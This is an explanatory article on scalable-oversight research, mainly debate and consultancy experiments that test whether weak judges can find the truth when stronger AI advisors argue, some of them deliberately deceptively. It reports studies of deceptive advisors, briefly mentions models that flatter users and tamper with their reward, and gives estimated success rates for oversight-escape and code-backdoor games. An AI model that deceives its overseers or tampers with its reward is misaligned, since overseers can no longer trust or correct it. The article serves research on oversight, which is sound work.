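# Measuring whether a weak judge can identify the truth when stronger advisors argue over expert-level questions

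## The problem of supervising someone who knows more than you

Suppose a person who cannot program has to say which of two database queries correctly finds the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) give this example in *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* and remark that even experts find it hard to choose between the two queries by reading them. One query collects the first names of all the cat owners, then the first names of all the dog owners, and returns the names that appear in both lists. This query's mistake shows up on a database with only two students: Alice Jones, who owns a dog, and Alice Smith, who owns a cat. The query returns "Alice", although neither student owns both animals, and a person who cannot program can see that this is wrong.

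Zhong and colleagues built a system that searches for small databases of this kind, on which candidate queries give different results. Eleven students with no experience of the query language looked at the databases and picked the output they thought was right. Their combined answers identified the correct query for 75 percent of 240 requests, the same rate as the database experts who had labelled the requests. The language model that wrote the candidates ranked the correct query first 59 percent of the time.

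So people can sometimes check work they cannot read, provided they see the right test. In that study, a neutral search procedure produced the tests. The task is harder when the only help comes from advisors who may be mistaken or dishonest. An honest advisor could point to the two Alices, but a dishonest one could offer a database on which the faulty query happens to give the right answer and call that a thorough check. The person judging has to decide whom to believe, and researchers can measure how often that person decides correctly.

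Developers of AI systems meet this problem in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, and training adjusts the model towards outputs that earn high ratings. In a common variant, another model does the rating. Developers rely heavily on these ratings for the reward when no program can check an answer, as in creative writing or the design of scientific experiments (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*). If the judge rejects a good answer, the model only misses a reward, but if the judge accepts a bad one, the model learns that flawed reasoning is acceptable. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) worry about where this could lead, citing experiments in which language models that had learned to exploit inaccurate training signals in simple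 ways, such as telling people what they want to hear, went on to tamper with their own reward.

### Terms

*Scalable oversight* means methods that let a weaker supervisor correctly supervise a more capable AI system, often with AI help. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) add the difficult condition that the supervision must keep working after models reach broadly human-level performance, including when a model is trying to mislead.

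The *judge* is the person or weaker model that must decide which answer is right, or whether a single proposed answer is right. An *advisor* is any stronger person or model that argues to the judge. In a *debate*, two advisors contest an answer before the judge. (The word also refers to a separate line of work in which several models discuss a question and vote, with no weaker judge.) In a *consultancy*, only one advisor argues to the judge, and in the standard form the experimenters assign that advisor the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues explain this as a stand-in for the worst case of training on human feedback, where the people giving feedback cannot tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

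*Ground truth* is the answer that the experimenters treat as correct when they score the judge, but it can be wrong. Zhong and colleagues rechecked the 240 expert-written queries in their sample and corrected 61. *Judging accuracy* is the share of questions on which the judge's verdict matches the ground truth. *Unaided accuracy* is the same judge's accuracy on the same questions without an advisor.

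### Sandwiching

Researchers worry about situations in which nobody can tell whether an AI system is right, but to score a judge, somebody has to know the answer. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this problem called *sandwiching*. Researchers pick a task at which a model is more capable than a group of non-experts but less capable than a group of experts. The non-experts then supervise the model using any method they like, but without help from the experts or anything the experts have written. At the end, the experts evaluate how well the non-experts did.

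Bowman and colleagues borrow an example from Cotra in which a language model has absorbed more medical research than any one clinician has read, along with a great deal of outdated and mistaken medical writing. A group of people with no medical training tries to get the model to give only sound advice, without consulting a clinician or a medical text. They might accept only advice that the model gives consistently under many different phrasings and supports with reasonable-sounding evidence. They keep trying until they are convinced that they have succeeded. Experts then compare the result with what the model does under their own careful supervision. If the non-experts were wrong to be convinced, the researchers change the method and start again. The aim is a method that works on the first attempt, without an expert to catch errors.

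According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, if a procedure lifts non-experts to expert performance, that is evidence that experts using the same procedure could get reliable work from a system better than themselves. This is an extrapolation, and no sandwiching experiment can check whether it holds for systems better than experts.

Bowman and colleagues also ran a first, simplified version without the experts, scoring people against the answer keys of two existing tests, MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU is a set of exam questions at levels from high school to professional. For QuALITY, which asks about stories of about 5,000 words, participants had five minutes per question, too little to read the story. In both tests, participants could chat freely with an AI assistant that was often wrong.

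| | People unaided | Best result for the model alone | People with the model | Published estimate for experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57.2% | 65.6% | 75.4% | 90.0% |
| QuALITY, timed | 48.6% | 66.9% | 76.8% | 93.5% |

People working with the model scored higher than the model alone and higher than they did unaided. But the samples were small, with 100 questions per condition and four participants per test, after the researchers had removed one unusually strong performer from each group of five. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which would not happen in real oversight. When the group's pooled answer to an MMLU question reached the highest possible confidence, 99 percent, it was right only 81 percent of the time. The assistant's developers had also trained it to be helpful, and although it made errors, nobody had asked it to defend them.

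Sandwiching can also be used for tasks other than choosing between answers. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, applied it to people who commission software from an AI system but cannot properly specify or inspect it. Their system asks the user a series of small multiple-choice questions and builds a requirements document from the replies. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the writer, the document included 55 percent of the user's intended requirements, compared with 36 percent after ordinary chat. Language models played both the users and the evaluators in these runs, so the result is better evidence about the questioning procedure than about human supervisors.

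### The claim behind debate

A helpful assistant that makes mistakes is one kind of untrustworthy advisor. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) addresses a worse kind. It proposes training AI systems by having two of them compete in a debate game. Both receive a question and state an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge decides which system said the most true and useful things, and that system wins while the other loses. The proposal depends on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

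"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans his way. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The full case for either place would cover beaches, temperatures, prices and every other destination, which is far too much for a judge to consider. The debate follows a single line of argument, with each side picking the point where it thinks the other is weakest. If both pick well, the outcome is evidence about how the whole argument would have ended.

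Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, makes this idea precise. It models the judge as a procedure H that runs in a reasonable ("polynomial") amount of time and returns yes or no. Alone with a question q, the judge computes H(q) and can settle only easy problems, the class P. If one advisor may supply a piece of evidence x, the judge can settle any question where a good x exists and is easy to check, the class NP. If a second advisor may then reply with y, the first wins only if some x holds up against every possible y, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each further turn adds another ∃ or ∀. With a polynomial number of turns and perfect play on both sides, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

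Counting primes shows how this can work. Alice states how many primes are below some very large number, and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her figure for at least one half must also be false. Bob names that half, Alice splits it again, and so on until they disagree about whether a single number is prime. A range of about a million numbers takes twenty halvings, and the judge only has to add, subtract and test that last number.

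Irving and colleagues call these results analogies. The proof assumes perfect players and a judge who applies a fixed procedure, and they say that whether people can fill the judge's role is an empirical question. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research agenda from later in 2018, leaves open whether the truth keeps its advantage in debates over statements that are hard to fact-check, and whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano raised a more specific problem, which *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) calls *obfuscated arguments*. The debater on the wrong side builds a long, complicated chain of reasoning, and the debater on the right side may know that the conclusion is false but cannot locate the error and give a short, simple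 rebuttal.

### The digit experiment

The 2018 paper also contains the first measurement of a judge under debate. Language models at the time were too weak to argue in words, so Irving and colleagues used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image-recognition network trained in advance to name a digit from a few randomly chosen pixels of the pen stroke. The two debaters saw the whole image. Each stated which digit it was, one truthfully and one falsely, and then they took turns revealing one pixel of the stroke at a time, for a total of four or six. They could choose which pixels to reveal but could not lie about them. The judge saw only the revealed pixels, and the debater whose digit it scored higher won.

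Assigning one debater to lie departs from the debate proposal, which doesn't require either debater to lie. The proposal's reasoning was that if the honest side beats any liar, honesty is the winning strategy, and systems that learn to debate well should end up honest.

| Pixels shown | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar not tied to one digit | Debate, both digits fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
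| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

The last column, which contains the paper's headline figures, isn't directly comparable with the first, because the judge alone had to pick one digit out of ten, whereas with both digits fixed it had only two to choose between. In return, the experimenters played a game for each of the nine wrong digits and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of them worked. The middle column is still the closer match, because the judge chose among all ten digits and any wrong choice counted as a win for the liar. In that column, debate added 15 points with six pixels and 11.5 with four. The rest of the gain in the last column came from making the liar commit to a single digit.

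The rules on what advisors may show the judge can matter as much as whether the advisors are honest. The liar succeeded mostly on a few digits, and found it particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule that debaters could reveal only pixels of the stroke, which kept an honest debater from disproving an 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

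### Three separate questions

The judge plainly did better with debate in the digit game, but that is only one of the questions about debate, so a figure like 88.9 percent isn't enough to evaluate the method as a whole.

The paper compares the contest with showing the judge random pixels, which nobody would choose as a way to inform a judge. It gives no result for a single player picking all the pixels, so we can't tell from the figures how much of the improvement came from the contest and how much from having someone select informative evidence. Choosing a fair baseline is a large part of designing these experiments.

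The gain might also not last if the advisors were trained to win. The digit game provides unusually good evidence on this question. Its debaters chose each move by a search that tried thousands of continuations on the judge itself, so they were already playing close to their best against it, and the honest debater still won most of the time. Experiments in language have often provided weaker evidence. Kenton and colleagues instructed their models to argue a side without training them to do so, and they state that their results are not direct evidence about debate as a training method. A judge may cope well with a model that is only instructed to defend a wrong answer, but still fail against one that training has repeatedly rewarded for getting wrong answers past that same judge.

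## Choosing the questions and setting the gap between judge and advisor

Experimenters need questions with known answers to test a judge with any advisor, honest or not. The judge must be unable to find the answer alone, and the advisor must usually be able to find it, because an honest advisor who doesn't know the answer can't help the judge. Few sets of questions meet all of these conditions, and those that do stop meeting them as models improve.

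### GPQA

The usual model for such a set is GPQA, which Rein, Hou and colleagues published in 2023, partly with oversight experiments in mind. It has four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by people who had or were working towards a doctorate in one of these fields. A second expert in the same field answered and commented on each question, the writer revised it, and a third expert answered the revised version. Three people with similar training in a different field then tried the question with free use of the web, spending more than half an hour on it on average.

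The experts chose the right option 65 percent of the time and the outsiders 34 percent, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a directory of AI tests. Guessing gives 25 percent, so the outsiders, who were clever and had a search engine and plenty of time, scored only nine points above chance. That is good evidence that such a judge can't find the answers alone.

LabIndex, an unsigned catalogue of benchmarks, reports that expert accuracy rises to 74 percent if we discount clear mistakes that came to light afterwards. On the other 26 percent, either the expert didn't know enough or the writer's answer was wrong, and we can't tell which from the score alone. Researchers therefore often prefer GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions chosen because the experts agreed on the answers and the outsiders got them wrong. Expert accuracy on this subset is 81.3 percent.

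Models have since overtaken the experts. In 2023, GPT-4's best score in tests by Rein and colleagues was 39 percent. By 1 September 2026, Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page listed three models from three companies at about 95 percent, and the firm had stopped testing new releases on the benchmark. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, calls GPQA "clearly saturated".

A frontier model is now a competent advisor on graduate-level science, and people without the training are presumably no better at these questions than they were in 2023. This helps oversight experiments, which need an advisor who knows more than the judge. But experimenters have to keep human judges away from AI tools, since unrestricted web access now includes models that score 95 percent. If the judge is itself a model, experimenters have to find one that is still weak enough.

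GPQA also no longer fits the sandwiching design, in which the model scores below the experts. The best models now outscore them, so when a model's answer differs from the answer key, the model may be correct. LabIndex cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 8 percent of the Diamond questions may be invalid, and the best models miss only about 5 percent.

### Too easy and too hard

If a judge is right 95 percent of the time without help, even perfect advice can add only five percentage points, which a small experiment will not detect. Easy questions cause a further problem in a debate because the advisor defending the wrong answer has very little to work with. The judge may do well because the liar's case is hopeless, and the result would then not show how the judge would do against a competent liar.

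Questions that are too hard cause a different problem. If neither advisor can solve the question, the one defending the right answer does so by luck or assignment and can't explain why it is right. The judge then hears two confident but mistaken arguments. A poor score in that case isn't evidence that judges are easy to mislead, because neither advisor could show the judge which answer was right.

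Elasky and Nakasako's experiment included questions that were too easy for the debaters and questions that were too hard. GPT-5-mini argued to a GPT-5-nano judge, and Qwen3-8B argued to a smaller Qwen3-4B judge. On a coding dataset, both GPT-5-mini debaters produced correct solutions in 82 percent of rounds, so most rounds contained no wrong solution for the judge to reject. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, both debaters were correct in 44 percent of rounds with GPT-5-mini and 6 percent with Qwen3-8B. Debate did not meaningfully improve the judges' accuracy over consultancy in either model family. Question difficulty may explain part of that result, but the models also differed in other ways, so the experiment can't isolate the cause.

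The judge can be too weak as well. The June 2026 update of Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's later work, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, reports improvements from debate only for judges above a certain level of capability. A wider gap does not always make a better test, because a judge who can't follow any argument gives the same verdicts whatever the advisors do.

Questions of graded difficulty can show where judging accuracy falls, but *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fall can have two causes. Judges might find harder debates harder to evaluate, without any systematic advantage for dishonesty. Or the truth might become less of an advantage in the argument, so that debaters on both sides do better by making dubious claims. The second would be much worse for debate as a training method, because it would reward debaters for arguing dishonestly, but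 an accuracy score alone can't distinguish the two.

One dataset contains both correct and flawed worked solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding, law and Lojban, a constructed language. Experts marked where the error was, or what it was, in most of the flawed solutions. Experimenters can use these annotations to check whether a debater attacked the actual error or persuaded the judge with a bad objection that happened to support the right answer.

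### When the answer key is wrong

Suppose each question has two options, the judge is right with probability *a*, and the key is wrong with probability *e*. The judge's verdict matches the key in two situations: when both are right, and when both are wrong, since with only two options two wrong answers must be the same one. If the key's errors are independent of the judge's, the measured accuracy *m* is

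m = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

Errors in the answer key pull scores towards chance. On questions with two possible answers, if 10 percent of the key is wrong, a judge who is right 90 percent of the time scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, or 82 percent. A perfect judge scores 90 percent, and a judge who guesses still scores 50. If a fraction e of the key is wrong, differences between scores are multiplied by 1 − 2e, so with 10 percent errors a true gain of ten points from debate appears as eight.

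Anyone who knows *e* can reverse the calculation with a = (m − e) / (1 − 2e). This assumes that the judge's errors are independent of the key's, but question writers and judges can share a popular misconception, in which case the judge's wrong answer is marked correct. The same judge and key are each wrong on 10 percent of questions. The judge scores 100 percent if they are wrong on exactly the same questions, and 80 percent if they are never wrong on the same one. The 82 percent expected under independence is close to the bottom of that range.

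In a debate, an error in the answer key also reverses the debaters' roles, because the experimenters assign the "honest" debater to the key's answer. That debater then defends a falsehood, and the supposed liar defends the truth. If debate works as its proponents hope, the judge sides with the supposed liar and is marked wrong, so a more effective method is penalised on more of the mislabelled questions.

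Errors on this scale turn up even in carefully made sets. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the original problems in FrontierMath, and a typical one takes a researcher in the relevant branch several hours. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released a corrected version on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 42 percent of problems by correcting 135 and removing 12, leaving 338.

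FrontierMath questions don't come with answer options, so the two-option formula doesn't apply. A solver who is wrong will hardly ever give the same wrong answer as the key, so measured accuracy is close to a(1 − e). If every one of those errors had made the stored answer wrong, a perfect solver would have scored about 58 percent on the old version. AI systems helped find the errors, which is awkward for this kind of research because the people who are supposed to supply the ground truth for the hardest questions already need help from the sort of system that the experiment is meant to test.

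Checking questions by hand is possible but leaves fewer to use. Recchia and colleagues asked experts to mark which items were unambiguous and ready to use. In a set of adversarially selected medical exam questions, 222 of 319 items passed, and in the Lojban set, 120 of 192 passed. In a set they built on GPQA Diamond, 382 of 396 passed, as one would expect of questions that had already been through several rounds of review.

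Where possible, experimenters use a program to check whether answers are correct. It can run code against a set of tests, though there may be too few of them, or compare a puzzle solution with the stored grid. Elasky and colleagues chose competitive programming and ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the puzzles above, after finding that most of the benchmarks they surveyed were saturated or had noisy labels.

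Mathematics allows a stronger check, because a computer can check a proof written in the programming language Lean. A problem can therefore have a reliable verdict even if no person has ever solved it. Epoch AI used this method for a set of 68 mathematical problems. The main risk is then an error in translating the problem into Lean, because Lean checks the statement it is given, which may differ from the one the mathematicians had in mind. Fifty of the 68 translations came from an existing Google project and AI systems produced the other 18, and Epoch AI warns that these may contain errors.

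### Questions on which experts disagree

All of this assumes that a right answer exists and that a person or program can recognise it. Many of the questions people would most want AI systems to help with don't meet that assumption. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Proving a theorem is crisp because success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on it. Working out what a research paper implies is fuzzy because a good answer is hard to specify and reasonable experts may disagree.

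Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. Hardly anyone can define exactly what counts as a picture of a bus, but people agree about which pictures contain one, and that agreement can serve as ground truth. The difficult cases are those where human judgement is also systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled. An experimenter who scored judges against expert opinion in 1880 would have marked them wrong for doubting that the aether existed.

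Researchers studying whether an AI system is safe to deploy can't directly observe how a very capable system would behave if it had the chance to do serious harm. Instead, they run substitute tests, decide how far the results carry over, and combine many pieces of evidence that share assumptions and methods. If two advisors argued over whether ten such studies together show that a system is safe, experts might disagree about how to weigh the overlap between the studies, even if every figure were correct. The experimenter would then have no answer key to score the judge against.

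Experimenters usually remove questions that experts disagree about. Recchia and colleagues, for example, excluded from their evaluations any sentence that lacked a majority verdict of correct or flawed from the expert annotators. This is sensible if you want a clean score, but it means that the great majority of questions in these experiments have clear answers. Any claim that the findings about judges also hold for questions without clear answers therefore has to rest on argument.

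### Three ways to make a gap

Given good questions, the experimenters still have to arrange for the advisor to know more than the judge.

The easiest way to create a gap is to hide information from the judge. In the debate experiments that use QuALITY, the advisors read a story that the judge can't see. This imitates an advisor who has seen evidence that the supervisor has no time or permission to read. It also gives the experimenter excellent control, because showing the judge the text removes the gap and reveals how well the same judge would do with full information. But the judge could understand every sentence of the story, so an apt quotation may settle the matter. A quotation can't always close the gap when a system understands chemistry better than its supervisor. Elasky and colleagues note that the advantage of debate weakens when the judge can see the passage, which suggests that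 part of the gain comes from having someone retrieve the evidence rather than from better checking.

Alternatively, the experimenters can recruit judges who lack the training. A layperson facing a chemistry question may have the whole text and still not know what would count as a good reason. This is the closest imitation of the situation that worries researchers, in which a supervisor doesn't understand the work. It is imperfect because the gap covers only one subject. An intelligent adult who knows no chemistry still notices when someone contradicts themselves or dodges a question, and people may not keep that advantage over systems that are better than them at everything. People also learn during the experiment, and they are slow and expensive, so these experiments tend to be small.

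The third option is to use a weaker model as the judge. The experimenter can collect thousands of verdicts, give the judge no memory of earlier questions, and vary the gap by swapping models. A weaker model's disadvantage is also more general than that of a layperson who lacks knowledge of one subject. Recchia and colleagues suggest choosing judges separately for each dataset, so that a model that does badly on it judges one that does well.

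However, a small model's mistakes may have little in common with a person's. It might miss a contradiction that any adult would notice, or know an obscure fact that few people do. Bowkis and colleagues warn that shared data and training may make the outputs of AI systems more alike than those of different people. They are discussing research agents, but the concern applies here too. A judge from the same model family as the advisor could share its blind spots, and an experiment with such a pair would show less about a human judge than it seems to.

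### The NYU code debates

A group at New York University tested debates about programming with judges who had no training in it. Its account, *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, shows how a gap that seems very large in theory can fail to appear in practice. Most earlier debate experiments had hidden a text from the judge, but this group wanted a judge who could see everything and didn't understand it.

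For each question, the judge saw a short Python function, an input, and two possible outputs, and had to say which output the function produces. One output was correct, and GPT-4 had invented the other to be plausible but wrong. The group tested both debate and consultancy, choosing at random which output the consultant argued for. The judge could question the models over several turns and had a web search box to provide a source of information that the models did not control.

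The consultancy condition also tested whether the AI system could exploit the judge's ignorance, which was the situation the group wanted to study. If a lone model arguing for the wrong answer often fooled the judges, the gap was real and debate had room to improve their accuracy. High accuracy in consultancy would suggest that the setup had failed to create that gap.

Each of two pilots had five judges with no coding experience, all of whom had judged in earlier debate experiments. In each pilot, every judge did two debates and two consultancies, which gave ten verdicts per condition, all on the same four questions. The first pilot used functions from HumanEval, a set of fairly simple programming tasks, with GPT-4 Turbo as the advisor. The second used harder functions from APPS, with Claude 3 Opus as the advisor.

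| | Pilot 1, debate | Pilot 1, consultancy | Pilot 2, debate | Pilot 2, consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average confidence in the right answer | 75.5% | 82% | 65.5% | 70% |
| Average number of turns | 5.5 | 7.4 | 7.6 | 8.1 |
| Average number of web searches | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.8 |

Ten verdicts per condition are too few for the difference between debate and consultancy to mean anything, and the two wrong verdicts in the first pilot's debates were on the same question. One question used a function that looks like the standard routine for writing a number in another base, which would turn 8 into 22 in base 3. As printed, though, the function subtracts the base at each step instead of dividing by it, and a patient reader who follows the steps gets 222. One judge in the first pilot reported working through a question's computation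 by hand in this way and reaching one of the two outputs without relying on the models, so the judge's supposed ignorance was no obstacle on some of these questions.

The dishonest advisors also argued very poorly. In one question, a function counts the sentences that begin with the word "I", and the input is "Hello world", so the correct output is 0. A consultant defending the answer 1 told the judge that the function works through an "abstract evaluative condition" and supports a metaphorical reading of how sentences begin. In a debate on another question, one side called its own answer implausible. The group tried to get GPT-4 Turbo to make concrete claims about the code, but its claims were mostly vague.

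The group responded with harder questions and a different model, and ran into the opposite problem. Claude 3 Opus refused to help if the prompt hinted at misleading anyone, so the group had to remove those instructions. On easy questions, the model still refused or switched sides and argued for the correct output. On harder ones, it argued for wrong outputs more readily but also made more mistakes when defending the right ones. The group gave each side a step-by-step record of the program running, altered for the side defending the wrong output. These records helped only a little, and one consultant told a judge that 14 is less than 5.

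In the published averages for the second pilot, judges put 65.6 percent confidence in the right answer when the consultant defended it and 87.5 percent when the consultant argued against it. For these to average 70 percent over ten consultancies, eight consultants must have defended the right answer and two the wrong one. At most two of the nine correct verdicts therefore involved a judge resisting a false argument. The judges' higher confidence in the right answer when the consultant argued against it also suggests that the false arguments were unpersuasive.

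The search box made little difference. Judges seldom used it, and some searched for the name of a single variable, not realising that programmers can choose any name and that a web search wouldn't explain it. The group found this discouraging. A capable liar could in principle invent a version of Python whose rules are consistent but false, and a judge with no outside source would have no way to tell. In a good test of debate, verdicts would depend on a few well-aimed searches.

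The group dropped the project in this form but said it did not regard the outcome as evidence against debate. The high accuracy in consultancy implied that the setting wasn't valid, because the models could not lie persuasively enough. The group suggested using models not trained to refuse, or training models to argue for wrong answers. It had also considered replacing the human judges with a model, but found this tricky because a model good enough to judge well probably knows the answers. The model would need to imitate a smart person who knows nothing about programming.

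Both advisors are more than two years old, and current models make far fewer mistakes in code, so the competence problem has probably eased. Whether current models will argue for a false answer with full effort is a separate question, and depends on their training.

### Measuring the size of the gap

Descriptions like "non-programmer" and "weaker model" don't quantify the gap between judge and advisor, so researchers can't use them to measure how judging accuracy changes as the gap grows.

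The simplest way to measure the gap is to have the judge and advisor answer the same questions alone and compare their scores. Elasky and colleagues did this for their five pairs of models and found gaps of 8.5 to 50 points. These gaps are easy to interpret, but they depend on the questions, since the same two models can score the same on an easy set and very differently on a hard one. The scores also reflect how often a model can produce an answer, whereas a judge has to check one, and people are often better at checking than at producing.

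Elo ratings offer a scale that doesn't depend on a single set of questions. The system comes from chess. Each player has a rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often one beats the other. If the judge has rating E_J and the opponent E_O, the judge's expected chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_O − E_J)/400))

Equal ratings give 50 percent. A deficit of 400 points gives 1/11, or about 9 percent.

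Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, used two kinds of Elo rating to study how oversight changes with the gap in ability. They took ratings of general ability from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They then had models play four oversight games against one another, including debate, and rated each model separately as the overseer and as the model trying to escape oversight. Plotting the game ratings against the general ratings shows how much performance in each role changes as general ability increases.

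They expected each plot to have a flat stretch, a slope and another flat stretch. Below some level of ability a model can't play the game at all, above another level it already plays as well as anyone can, and extra ability helps only between those levels. The pattern was clear in a simple counting game. Questions that are too hard or too easy cause the same problem, except that here the player's ability varies instead of the question's difficulty.

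Engels and colleagues had two debaters take opposite sides of a question for three rounds. A judge that had not seen any source text then read the transcript and picked a winner. They used 13 models and 20 questions from each of four datasets. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, models with higher general ratings were better judges but were no better at getting judges to choose the wrong side. Engels and colleagues had expected the second finding, because a stronger model arguing for the wrong side also faces a stronger opponent. Results were similar on QuALITY and a set of logic puzzles, but on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, ability made little difference in either role.

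Engels and colleagues call this promising because it suggests that a judge specialised in oversight might judge well even when the debaters are very persuasive. But a stronger judge may also know more of the answers before the debate starts, and a rating based on wins can't distinguish this from making better use of the debate. Like Kenton and colleagues, they only instructed their models to argue. They acknowledge that training the models to deceive would be more realistic, but they couldn't do it across their range of models.

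The figure people quote from this paper is a 51.7 percent success rate for debate when the overseen system is 400 general Elo points ahead. Engels and colleagues calculated this rate from the fitted lines; they did not observe it, because the strongest and weakest models in their debates were only 274 points apart. The calculation is for a chain of oversight in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks the next, with the number of links chosen to give the best odds.

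The estimate for debate is barely above chance, since a judge who picks a side at random in a single debate is right half the time. The corresponding estimates for the other games are lower, at 13.5 percent for Mafia (a party game in which players try to identify a hidden killer), 10.0 percent for finding backdoors in code, and 9.4 percent for a simulated attempt by an AI system to escape. Debate's apparent lead comes mostly from this difference in chance levels, because a player who acts at random in the other games almost never wins.

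## Choosing what to compare the judge with

Suppose judges answer two-option questions after hearing a debate and get 78 percent right. Whether that is a good result depends on how often the same judges, or somebody else, would have been right without the debate. The invented scores below could all come from one experiment.

| Comparison | Score | Debate at 78% is | What the difference shows |
|---|---|---|---|
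| Chance | 50% | 28 points better | Whether the verdicts carry any information |
| The judge unaided | 66% | 12 points better | Whether having advisors helps |
| The judge's answer just before the session | 60% | 18 points better | What the session did to the judge's opinion |
| Assigned consultancy | 68% | 10 points better | Whether a second advisor helps when the first is wrong half the time |
| Open consultancy | 82% | 4 points worse | Whether a second advisor helps when the first chooses its own answer |
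| Double consultancy | 78% | no different | Whether the advisors need to answer each other |
| The advisor's own answer, taken on trust | 88% | 10 points worse | Whether the judge improves on the advisor |
| Expert ceiling | 92% | 14 points worse | How much room for improvement remains |

Depending on the comparison, a researcher with these results could truthfully report that debate added 28 points, made no difference, or lost ten points, so leaving out a comparison can change what readers conclude.

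### Chance and the judge alone

Chance is the easiest comparison to beat, and judges often beat it under every protocol, so a score above chance is little help in choosing between protocols. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debate and consultancy, each with people and with GPT-4 as advisors. On questions with two options, the human judges scored between 74 and 84 percent in all four conditions.

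Comparing the judge with its own unaided accuracy shows whether the advisors helped at all. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) calls the unaided judge "naive" and has it answer questions about QuALITY stories that it cannot see. Quanta Magazine reports that the model judges were right 54 percent of the time without debate and 76 percent with debaters optimised for persuasion. This gain doesn't show that the judge needed two advisors, since one honest extract from the story might have been enough.

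The unaided judge is a harder baseline to beat when the judge sees the same material as the advisors. On such tasks, Kenton and colleagues found that debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone. They say that a significant gain over this baseline would be strong evidence for debate. Dan Valentine, who worked on the study by Khan and colleagues, proposed a similar test for the next generation of models. GPT-4 would judge debates, with no hidden text, on tasks where GPT-5 was much better. Valentine would count it against debate if GPT-4 did no better as a judge than it did answering directly.

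Experimenters can also ask each judge for an answer just before the first argument. Unlike a separate unaided test, this shows which verdicts changed. In the invented experiment, accuracy rises from 60 to 78 percent. For every hundred answers, the debates might have corrected 18 wrong ones and made no right ones wrong, or corrected 30 and made 12 wrong. The second pattern is more worrying because it means that debate regularly leads judges to abandon correct answers.

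The first answer is a low baseline, though, because the judge has barely started on the question. In the table, judges who get as much time alone as they would spend on a debate reach 66 percent, so about six of the 18 points may come from thinking for longer. The choice of baseline hardly mattered for Michael and colleagues, whose judges knew nothing about the stories. In 91 percent of debates, the judge started by giving each answer a probability between 45 and 55 percent. The two baselines can differ considerably on science questions, where judges often have a partial idea of the answer.

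### Assigned consultancy and its handicap

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy to find out what the second advisor in a debate adds. They had consultants argue for right and wrong answers equally often, partly so that the judge would start from even odds, as in a debate. With human advisors, judges were right in 84 percent of debates and 74 percent of consultancies. Dishonest consultants deceived the judge 40 percent of the time.

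This is still the most common comparison in debate research, and critics argue that it makes debate look better than it is. If the consultant defends each answer equally often, the judge's accuracy is

accuracy = ½ × (share of right answers accepted) + ½ × (share of wrong answers rejected)

A judge who always believes the consultant will score 50 percent, however much the consultant knows, because the experiment makes the consultant defend a wrong answer half the time. Outside the experiment, believing the same advisor might work very well, because nobody would be forcing it to defend wrong answers.

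Assigned consultancy also handicaps judges who can tell a better argument from a worse one. Suppose a judge hears a consultant defend the right answer and gives that answer a 90 percent chance of being right. In a separate session, the judge hears a consultant defend the wrong answer to the same question and gives it 80 percent. The judge has accepted both answers and scores one out of two, but would have chosen correctly by comparing the two arguments. Some of debate's lead over assigned consultancy may therefore come from showing the judge both arguments rather than from rebuttal. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that assigned consultancy is probably a weak baseline because consultants argue for the wrong answer half the time.

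### Letting the advisor choose

In *Open consultancy*, Fabien Roger (2024) argues that researchers should let the advisor choose its answer. In his proposal, developers train the advisor to pick a side and justify it as convincingly as possible, using the judge's ratings as the reward. After training, they take the side the advisor picks as the final answer. If a true answer is easier to defend than a false one, even an advisor with bad intentions earns more reward by defending the truth.

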